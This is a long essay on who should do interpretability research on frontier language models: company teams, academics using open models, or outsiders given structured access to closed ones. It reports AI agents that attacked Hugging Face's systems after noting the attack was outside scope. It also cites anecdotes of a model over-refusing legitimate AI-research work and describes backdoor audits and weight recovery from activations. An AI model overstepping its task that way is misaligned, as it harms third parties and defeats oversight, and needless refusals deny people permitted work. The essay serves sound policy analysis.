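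Others do not think the problem is close to solved either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that audits were "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, according to Axios. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic's goal for 2027 therefore looks ambitious. The case for company teams depends more on what they might soon be able to do than on any release they are known to have changed.

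### What takes a company team and what takes only access

The argument from unreleased models shows that somebody should study them before release, but not that it has to be the company's own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue anyway. Outside investigators could study the attack once they had the agents' records. Their evidence came from written reasoning rather than activations, but it suggests that access mattered more than employment. A company's own staff do have more time to study a model, since they can follow it throughout its training.

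The strength of the argument from resources depends heavily on the method. Both papers on attribution graphs list the same 27 authors, who all did the work at Anthropic, and Ameisen and colleagues say that training the replacement model can require significant up-front cost and effort. They also published guidance and code to help others repeat it. The J-lens needs far fewer resources. Working from an advance draft, Nanda and two junior researchers built one for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 short texts, and found that a coding agent could do most of the work. A rough version for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight specialised processors. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

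Nanda's group confirmed Anthropic's core claims but not all the details. The group couldn't reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because it made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. In its test of facts that need an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test gave little evidence that Qwen was reasoning in steps. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Anthropic's results on larger Claude models may well be correct, but checking them would require access to those models.

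Some experiments need much more than the ability to read activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with the version from before its training as an assistant. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the finished model was still processing the message. In the earlier version, it showed only words like "pain". In another experiment, they stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments and trained it to write a reflection on the ethical principles that applied. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody asked it to reflect. An outsider could run this second experiment only with the developer's training tasks and permission to retrain the model, which is much more access than most proposals for outside researchers would have to include.

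This ability to act on results is the best reason for having a team inside the company. No matter who finds a flaw, only the developer can retrain the model or cancel its release, and it will probably respond faster to colleagues who know how the training worked. But acting on results also creates a risk, which Amodei describes in another footnote. He thinks interpretability should work like a hidden exam. If a developer trains a model directly on what the scan shows, or keeps adjusting the training until the scan looks good, the scan is no longer an independent check. The reflection experiment comes close to this problem. Training Haiku to write about honesty also made "honest" appear in the lens, so finding that word there afterwards is weaker evidence about the model's character than it would have been before.

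Amodei's warning about the training process also largely applies to the people involved. A team that helps to shape a model and works for the company selling it is less independent than an outside examiner. Company teams also have a reason to present their findings favourably. Gurnee and colleagues write that a model with these patterns suppressed struggles with more complex reasoning, whereas Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

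Security is a reason to keep a model's weights on the developer's machines, but structured access for outside researchers would also keep them there. The company would still have to vet those researchers and limit what they could take away.

Amodei considers interpretability a natural fit for universities because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge computing resources, and he particularly wants neuroscientists to join. He complains that academia sometimes resists the field, citing reports that a major conference rejected a popular workshop on weak grounds. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warns that Anthropic will otherwise try to turn it into a commercial advantage. The prospect of that advantage may motivate competitors, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to keep its most useful results private. He wants governments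 to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He does not propose that companies let university researchers study the internals of their closed models.

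## The case for independent research on open models

Some university researchers think much of the field's research should use open models. They argue that with an open model, other groups can repeat an experiment, a project can run for years, and researchers can ask questions that aren't useful for building products. They also argue that researchers who depend on companies for models and money may end up studying what suits the companies.

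### What fully open models add

A commercial model can change or disappear while an academic is still studying it. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions of commercial systems, which the owners can restrict or withdraw at any time. A downloaded model stays the same, so a doctoral student can study it for four years and a sceptic elsewhere can rerun the student's experiments on identical weights.

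The weights of a finished model don't show what text it was trained on or how it changed during training. Chesterman and Loy, of the National University of Singapore, use the term "open-washing" for companies that release weights and code but withhold the training data. Fully open models come with the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same public text in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. The non-profit laboratory Ai2 publishes the training text, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models.

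In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used both the training data and the checkpoints to test whether a model does arithmetic better with numbers it has seen more often. They counted how often each number appears in the training text, gave the models addition and multiplication problems at several points in training, and compared accuracy on common and rare numbers. In models with 2.8 billion weights or more, a link between frequency and accuracy appeared only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The link was largely absent from the smaller models.

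A model that had learned a general procedure for adding should do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones. The link suggests that some of the larger models' accuracy came from having seen particular numbers often. But it is only a correlation, and common numbers such as 10 are also easier to calculate with. An open training record allows a stronger test, and Biderman and colleagues ran one on a different question, gender bias. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining training text, and finished the training again, which reduced the bias they measured.

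With only the final weights, nobody could have counted the numbers, worked out when the change happened or repeated the end of the training. The study of the 18-neuron grammar circuit also depended on Pythia's checkpoints.

Companies have the same records for their own models but have a legal reason to keep their data private, because many developers, as Chesterman and Loy note, trained their systems on copyrighted or pirated material. Fully open models have so far been limited in size. Even the largest Pythia is far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study how abilities found only in much larger models form.

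### Questions that no product needs answered

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends the field against its critics and argues that it should broaden its aims. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, so at least one large developer was willing to invite outside criticism.

Some sceptics think interpretability is impossible, either because the best models are bound to be the hardest to explain or because a faithful explanation of a complex system would be too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be simple enough to use.

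Others regard AI as engineering and think that building better models teaches more than analysing existing ones. Potts compares this to telling structural engineers they don't need models of wind shear. A related objection draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human knowledge. Potts's counterexample is how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied why the early scheme handled long texts badly and replaced it with schemes that scaled better, without building in human knowledge.

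Potts also argues that interpretability research has improved models, not just analyzed them. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of visualizing what an image network responds to and found a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, a type of language model that competes with the transformer. Potts also counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability. Under that definition, the claim that interpretability improves models is almost impossible to refute, because hardly anyone improves a model without first looking at what went wrong.

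Potts applies a stricter standard to safety and admits that he has no success story there. His example is the 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and found the causes through free-form analysis, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or particular activations. Under the looser definition Potts used earlier, the free-form analysis would count as interpretability and this would be a success. The stricter standard is more informative, but applying it throughout would shorten his list of improvements. Anthropic's J-lens readings from its audits came after the essay, and it isn't clear that they provide the missing safety success.

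If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on massive adversarial behavioural testing. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He advises the field to do deeper theoretical work, analyse phenomena that people care about, improve more models, and "diversify away from AI safety". He says interpretability is already helping linguistics and cognitive science.

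That advice suits universities, where researchers can study verb agreement in detail without needing a commercial use for the work. But following it could cost them grants from charities worried about catastrophic risk.

Companies can fairly reply that they study such questions too. In one of the best-known examples of learning something new from a model, researchers extracted chess concepts from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Chesterman and Loy accept that companies do some work of this kind, but argue that it always has to compete with the companies' own money-making projects. They therefore want universities to take on neglected subjects such as rare diseases and languages with little digital text.

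### What companies publish and what they neglect

Chesterman and Loy rely on one study for evidence that profit affects the choice of topics in AI safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They split each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies had 1,527.

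To find papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "interpretability", then had a language model check the results. This left 1,178 papers before the adjustment for authorship. A language model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and interpretability and transparency.

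Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and that work on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Their separate keyword search for risks that arise once people use a product matched 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table gives the number of matching papers for each risk, and their share of all the papers from that group.

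| Risk or setting | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
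| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies gave medicine and misinformation much less attention than universities did, but gave about twice as much to accuracy, which their customers care about. That fits the idea that commercial interests guide companies' choices. But the two groups hardly differed on flattery and persuasion, where a company might most want to avoid bad news. Universities were free to study all these risks and mostly didn't, so profit can't be the only reason for the neglect. Lack of data is probably another. Companies keep the records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues want them to give outside researchers controlled access. Open models would not solve this, because their weights contain no record of how people use ChatGPT or Claude.

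Strauss and colleagues include interpretability in their study's charts but draw no conclusion about it. Their summary for general readers, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), lists it among the concerns that make up 96 per cent of companies' safety research. That figure is wrong, because the remaining 4 per cent is a share of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, of which only 255 concerned safety and reliability.

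Their method also makes interpretability research hard to count. Each paper could have only one category, and the definition of alignment included deception, so a study that used a model's activations to detect lying might well have been counted as alignment. The language model might have excluded a study of grammar as unrelated to safety, yet independent groups are supposed to protect this kind of research. The sample also leaves out Northeastern, the Technion and the non-profits, where much interpretability research takes place.

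Companies can point out that they publish many papers that other researchers use. Their papers in the sample had 78 citations each on average, against 22 for the universities, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign of the companies' power over the research agenda, but citations can equally show that the work was useful. A single missing paper can also change the totals substantially. The data omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations and record only 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total.

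Publishing may be in decline. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

### Asking the government for help

Researchers who don't want to depend on companies need other funding. In March 2025, David Bau of Northeastern University and three colleagues made their case to the US government, which was preparing a national plan for AI. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the country that understands AI will lead in it, much as companies that understand biochemistry lead in medicine. They compared the developers of closed models to AOL, which once controlled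 internet access for millions of people but lost out to companies that made the open web easier to use.

The analogy proves little, but Bau and colleagues also had a more concrete complaint. They said OpenAI was the first to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but research on the internals of such models concentrated on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its weights were open and OpenAI's were not. If that is right, a company's decision to close a model had already changed what academics studied, although Bau and colleagues give no count of papers. They named Meta as the only American company that released large models openly. In August 2025, OpenAI addressed part of the complaint by releasing open-weight reasoning models, but without their training data.

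Bau and colleagues proposed a common standard for structured access rather than asking companies to publish their weights. They also asked for a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, computing power reserved for interpretability, and long-term funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Some of the group had an interest in the outcome. Bau runs NDIF, and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company.

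The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". According to Breaking Defense, the plan's main concern was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That recommendation mentions neither NDIF nor a standard for access to closed models. The plan encourages open-weight AI under a separate heading. It gave official support to the subject of Bau and colleagues' submission, but nothing shows that the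 submission was the reason.

Through the programme that followed, AI Forge, DARPA promises university teams access to frontier-scale models and computing power for problems that lack "immediate commercial payoff" (*AI Forge*, 2026). One of the programme's challenges is to turn causal methods from academic demonstrations into tools that predict how a model will behave. Another is to trace the failures of long-running agents without access to their internals.

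AI Forge gives universities the lead, but it doesn't make them independent. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped decide the challenges, and DARPA hopes the companies will later invest in the results. Projects last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. That is a lot of money for a university group, but a year is short for the kind of project open models make possible. Chesterman and Loy warn that governments can also use research funding to discipline universities, so a group that swaps company money for public money may end up serving the government's priorities instead of a company's.

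### How to tell whether companies have changed academic research

Strauss and colleagues compared what companies and universities publish, but showing that companies had changed what academics study would require following the academics over time. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing researchers who received a company's money or model access with similar researchers who applied and were turned down. If the first group moved towards the company's preferred topics and the second didn't, the support would be the likely cause. Companies would have to release the names of unsuccessful applicants, or at least let someone trustworthy analyse the list.

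Academics with company support might change topics, report fewer failures of the company's methods, or need the company's approval before they publish. Strauss and colleagues describe such approval as typical of academic partnerships but cite no examples. Copies of the agreements would help to show whether it is.

Academics may take up a method after a company promotes it simply because they find it useful, so this alone would not prove that companies set the agenda. A shared interest in catastrophic risk does not prove it either. Strauss and colleagues think this interest spread from companies into universities, but they also trace its intellectual roots to university centres at Oxford and Berkeley.

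Bau's complaint about DeepSeek would be easier to test than most. Researchers name the models they study, so anyone could count the papers on each model before and after a company releases its weights or stops releasing them. A sharp change would show that companies' decisions about openness affect which models academics study, even when the companies don't fund the research. Someone would have to read the papers more closely to find out whether their research questions had changed too.

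## The case for giving outsiders deeper access to closed models

Some researchers propose giving outsiders structured access to the internals of closed models. They think that company teams and open models are not enough. A company team works for the organisation whose models it examines, and what researchers learn from an open model such as Pythia may not hold for Claude or GPT.

Toby Shevlane's *Sharing powerful AI models* (2022) was an early proposal to let outsiders use a model through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer could prevent misuse and still allow safety research. His example was OpenAI's interface to GPT-3, which accepted and returned text. Interpretability research would need an interface that does more. A researcher interested in the sentence about the keys might send a thousand labelled sentences to the developer's server, which would record the activations,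 train a probe on them and return only the probe's accuracy. For activation patching, the researcher would name a layer and a word and get back the new probabilities of "is" and "are". NDIF already runs outsiders' experiments on large open models, so the basic technique exists.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed twelve researchers to find out how much access researchers need. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as its size and training data.

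Of the 66 papers Bucknall and Trager collected, 25 were about interpretability. Researchers studied their own organisation's models in 14 of these, open models in nine, and a combination of sources in two. None of the 25 relied only on a developer's commercial interface. Across all 66 papers, company researchers used only in-house models in 26 of their 37 papers, and academics did so in one of their 18. The sample leans towards companies because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them.

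Seven interviewees based mainly at universities said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One gave the example of asking a model to let *x* stand for a word and then use *x* in its place. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in searching them for the mechanism. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager cite an online essay that attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback. The essay's author later learned from several sources that the model had received no such training, so the explanation was wrong.

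Interpretability research needed the most access. "You'd need everything", one interviewee said, including full access to the model's code. Yet Bucknall and Trager left internals out of their proposed research interface, which would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, model versions that stay available, families of related models and better documentation. They considered internals too sensitive and the methods that used them too immature. Most interpretability researchers were still working on very small models in 2023, so lack of access to large ones was not yet holding them back.

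The argument that the methods are immature is weaker now, though the concern about sensitivity remains. Anthropic has since traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and applied the J-lens to Claude Opus 4.6, so company researchers have methods that work on models whose internals outsiders can't access.

### Three levels of access

People who audit models made the case for going beyond Bucknall and Trager's interface. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that their expectations bias which ones they try. For example, an auditor may be looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, so an auditor who tries inputs one by one will almost certainly miss the right one. Gradients can narrow the search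 by indicating which changes to an input bring the model closer to the bad behaviour.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels based on such arguments. They wrote for outside evaluators, who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the levels also determine which interpretability methods researchers can use.

| Level | What the developer provides | What an interpretability researcher could do |
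|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, including from training snapshots and from versions without safety training or filters | Test behaviour and follow how it changes during training |
| AL2 | The above, plus output probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the outsider's own data | Measure the agreement gap, or train a model to have a known flaw |
| AL3 | The above, plus full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the outsider specifies | Use probes, patching and circuit discovery and, with enough computing power, train sparse autoencoders |

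AL2 is less useful for interpretability than its label, "grey-box", suggests. Charnock and colleagues count a view of activations as grey-box access, but their proposed AL2 package omits it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the same three levels but includes selected activations in AL2. A company could therefore say it offers AL2 whether or not outsiders can see the activations needed to train a probe. Training-data attribution is difficult even at AL3, which gives outsiders a detailed breakdown of the datasets but not necessarily the texts themselves.

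The levels are also an attempt to interpret European rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum and corresponds to the code's "best practice", that AL2 corresponds to its more demanding "state of the art" and is "clearly within reach", and that AL3 goes beyond anything companies now do. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That is much longer than the week or less that evaluators had with some Claude models, but researchers usually need far more time to find a new mechanism. The code also concerns the assessment of serious risks, so it doesn't entitle a linguist to access for studying verb agreement in Claude.

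Charnock and colleagues have good reasons to expect more from AL3, but their evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. An exercise in which teams searched an Anthropic model for a deliberately hidden objective comes closer to testing such access.

### Studying a model and using it as an assistant

Interpretability researchers may want to study a frontier model, or they may want to use it to write code and run experiments on another model. For the second purpose, they need a capable version, enough computing time and few refusals, but they don't need access to the model's activations.

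Most of the recent argument about "model access parity" concerns this second purpose. Cleo Nardo introduced the phrase on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2026. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) warns that AI companies' own staff may soon have much better models than safety researchers, auditors and other outsiders. Companies might keep their best models to themselves or release them months late. They might add safeguards that block legitimate work, charge more than outsiders can pay, or reserve special training for their own tasks. Nardo wants outsiders to make closing the gap a top priority for the next six to twelve months, because they could then direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour to making AI safe.

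Nardo estimates the size of the gap using a forecast called the AI Futures model. In its scenario for February 2029, a company's newest model speeds up software research 84-fold, compared with ninefold for a model three months older and 3.3-fold for one six months older. Nardo expects these figures to overstate the disadvantage for outsiders, whose work often benefits less from automation than software does. The figures are also projections of how harmful a delay could become if progress accelerated sharply, so they don't measure the harm today.

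Readers disagreed with several of Nardo's points. One thought that access for studying models matters about as much as access for using them, and requires different things, such as fine-tuning and a view of internals. This reader was fairly optimistic that outsiders would get such access, expecting that as models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees and will build more secure interfaces that they can also open to others. The reader thought the added risk could be small if there were a fifth as many outsiders as employees. Another reader doubted that companies would stop releasing their best models, because their revenue depends on selling better ones. A third welcomed closing off public access as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should keep their access.

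Nardo did not expect safeguards to be much of an obstacle, but several readers reported otherwise. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for research on keeping AI systems under control, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable refused a wider range of work. Another complained that Fable blocked anything to do with training a model from scratch, even a toy model, but later admitted giving up after very few attempts. Someone else had used Fable for about two million tokens of work, including interpretability experiments on GPT-2 and two small Pythia models, without trouble. These anecdotes suggest that refusals are erratic, but nobody in the discussion had counted them.

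Nardo also doubts that better security would be enough to win access. When Anthropic restricted its more powerful Mythos model to selected partners, it chose organisations whose software a great many people depend on, so a safety group with excellent security would not have qualified. *Third party model access* (2026), the forum's page on the subject, lists what outsiders should do if they fail to get parity as an open question, and one suggestion is to join a company. That would solve the individual's problem but leave one fewer independent researcher.

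### What companies offer

Companies mostly support outside researchers by helping them use models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) collected the public terms of ten programmes for academic and non-profit researchers on 19 September 2026. Frontier AI companies ran six, and universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the others. The programmes provide credits, subscriptions and computing time. The table adds other arrangements companies have made, mostly with professional evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

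| Kind of access | Examples | Date | Enough to train a probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program; Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program and AI for Science credits (Lavinda) | Open on 19 September 2026 | No |
| Subscriptions | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers; 10,000 free or discounted places on Anthropic's plan for scientists (Lavinda) | Open on 19 September 2026 | No |
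| Early access | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (Charnock and colleagues) | 2025 | Not by itself |
| Fewer safeguards | A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions for METR, before release (comments on Nardo's post) | 2026 | Not by itself |
| Output probabilities | OpenAI (Charnock and colleagues) | 2023 | No |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI, on the customer's own data (Charnock and colleagues) | 2023 | No |
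| Activations and gradients | No known trial by outside evaluators on a closed model (Charnock and colleagues) | January 2026 | Yes, if a company offered it |
| On-site work | Embedded evaluators pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | Only if the agreement includes activations |

Access varies by company and evaluator. In July 2026, Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without its strict safeguards on AI research, according to a comment on Nardo's post. Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but the commenter who mentioned those programmes knew of no equivalent for AI research. Evaluators don't always disclose the access they have been given. A METR researcher said in the same discussion that METR had described its access only for models on which it had already published an evaluation.

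The most recent promise is to let evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match the commitment. Banking has a precedent, as some supervisors work full time in the banks they oversee.

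An embedded evaluator could talk to the staff and follow a model for months, which would remove the worst time pressure. But working inside the company doesn't automatically include permission to read activations. For interpretability research, the agreements would need to grant that permission, along with computing time for experiments and the right to publish. Even then, the evaluators' job would be to judge whether the company is behaving safely. They would be well placed to repeat a J-lens reading from a pre-release audit, but they could not replace a research programme open to universities.

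### The gap between an award and permission to use it

Academics who win access from a company may still have to wait for their own university's approval. Lavinda, a chemist, uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving access and having permission to use it for the intended research. She describes one case, her own. A company had awarded her a workspace with 25 places, which she wanted supervised students to use with scientific literature and public data. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She contacted the department and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later she had no decision, no request for documents and no name of anyone responsible, and the university had still not replied when she published.

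One case can't establish how common such delays are, and Lavinda had a personal stake in this one. Her review of the ten programmes is broader. She expected to find hidden requirements for universities in the application rules, but two separate AI-assisted readings found only three across all ten. The rules were much vaguer about what happens after an award. Six programmes did not say how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the public terms did not make clear that a recipient could start the intended work without further action by the university. That figure includes unclear cases, and the two readings often disagreed on how to classify individual programmes, so it is better evidence of poor documentation than of actual obstacles.

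Lavinda proposes that companies record how many recipients start, how long they take to start and whether they are still working after, say, 90 days. Universities could publish who makes decisions and how quickly. The University of Maryland already explains the ways its staff can obtain Claude.

This was an ordinary subscription for work with public data. Access to a closed model's activations would probably also involve a confidentiality agreement, security checks and rules about who owns the results. A university's lawyers would want to review all of these. Universities that already handle such contracts could start quickly, while researchers elsewhere might spend much of a fixed term waiting for an answer.

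### Theft, trade secrets, staff time and misuse

Companies have serious reasons to hesitate, most obviously that someone might steal the model. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Structured access prevents that kind of leak because no outsider holds a copy.

But raw activations can also give weights away. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

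y = Wx

Someone who records enough different inputs and outputs of such a step can put them side by side as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

In Pythia-1b, where *x* has 2,048 entries, 2,048 suitably different pairs would in principle be enough to recover one matrix. Real models add complications, but Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could recover the weights approximately "without significant difficulty". A safer interface would return the accuracy of a probe or the effect of a patch and keep the activations on the server. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations.

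Hurel and colleagues list further protections, including sealed hardware for computations on the weights, environments that block file exports, logs of every session, and accounts that expire automatically. Contracts can also require outsiders to destroy their data afterwards. The recommendations draw on three workshops and consultations, which involved 39 experts in total, some from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project.

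Their risk ratings are less helpful for interpretability because they group together permissions that a developer could grant separately. They rate read access to internals as a high risk for theft, but that category covers the weights as well as activations. They rate write access as the most dangerous kind overall because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safety training. That category also includes activation patching, which changes activations during a single run and leaves the weights unchanged. A company using these ratings to decide on a request to patch activations for one sentence could easily refuse for reasons that apply only to retraining the model.

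Trade secrets are harder to protect, since even modest access reveals something about a model's design. A model computes its scores for, say, 50,000 possible next tokens from a much shorter list of activations in its last layer. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries, so an outsider who collects enough scores can work out the list's length. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that any useful access to internals would reveal much about the architecture, but another believed that researchers could map where information travels in a model without learning the exact numbers.

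The usual contractual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement, which suits an auditor who reports to the company better than an academic who has to publish. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers might be unable to publish results that depend on secret details. The non-profit OpenMined has proposed a technical alternative in which outsiders write and test their code on a mock version of the system. The company then runs the code on the real model and checks the output. This could work well for repeating a published experiment, but it would be slow for exploratory research, in which researchers use each result to decide what to try next.

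Every such safeguard takes up staff time. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls they recommend, so a company creates more work for itself as it improves its protection against theft. The company also has to pay for the computing. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate each project from scratch, and a single member of staff to coordinate outside access. They acknowledge that sealed hardware still needs to become more efficient for large computations, and that current systems require all the parties to be online at once. They are confident that companies can manage the burden, largely because of how other industries handle inspections. Nobody has yet shown what it would cost to serve fifty university groups with different experiments on a frontier model.

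Misuse is mainly a problem with versions that have no safeguards, which a dishonest evaluator could ask for help with a cyberattack. Companies can vet people, limit each account to what the project needs, and require outsiders to report dangerous findings to the developer first. Many interpretability projects don't need an unrestricted version. Someone tracing how Claude matches verbs to subjects could work with the ordinary model and a fixed set of harmless sentences. A study of how a model represents knowledge about weapons would justify much stricter conditions.

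Somebody has to decide which projects qualify for deeper access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats this as a question of who gets which kind of access, from a company's own staff to regulators, outside researchers and the public. Hurel and colleagues cite the paper's warning that very strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". If a company's own managers choose, they can favour friendly researchers or turn down projects likely to embarrass them. Bucknall and Trager therefore suggest a board independent of the company's research, or an outside organisation handling applications for several companies. Either body would have to decide what counts as research and how far to trust each applicant, and small universities without a security department could easily lose out.

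## What outsiders can and cannot learn without frontier internals

Vetting researchers and building secure interfaces is worthwhile only if outsiders would learn something from a closed model's internals that they can't learn another way. Several groups have collected evidence on how much outsiders can learn from closed models' answers and open models' internals.

### The models researchers have chosen

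Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made the broadest count of which models researchers study. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed papers with no experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers, which left 184. They then looked up the score of the largest model in each paper on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge. They took most of the scores from two public leaderboards and estimated the few that were missing, mainly for BERT and its relatives, from models of similar size.

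Since February 2023, 60.6 per cent of the papers have used models that scored under 40 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that guessing earns. The difference in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 10.3 times as large.

These figures describe the field in 2024, and a different survey would have cited different papers. The selection also left out studies that used only closed models, so the figures can't show whether academics study weaker models than company teams do.

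Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the whole field, but two narrower sources suggest old models remain popular. One, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), reviews research up to July 2025 on what language models know about syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and four models released in 2018 or 2019 (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62 per cent. These figures include work from the years when the models were new, and the review reports a gradual move towards a wider choice of models.

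*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent's explanations of circuits with human ones. This required published circuits in which researchers had explained what each component does. The paper uses six such analyses, covering Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B and two sizes of GPT-2. The largest model, LLaMA-7B, has seven billion weights.

Studying an old model is sometimes sensible, since it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. But if most academics don't use the best open models, the secrecy of closed models can't be their main obstacle. Better hardware and software for large open models would probably help more of them than access to Claude or GPT would.

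### How far open models trail closed ones

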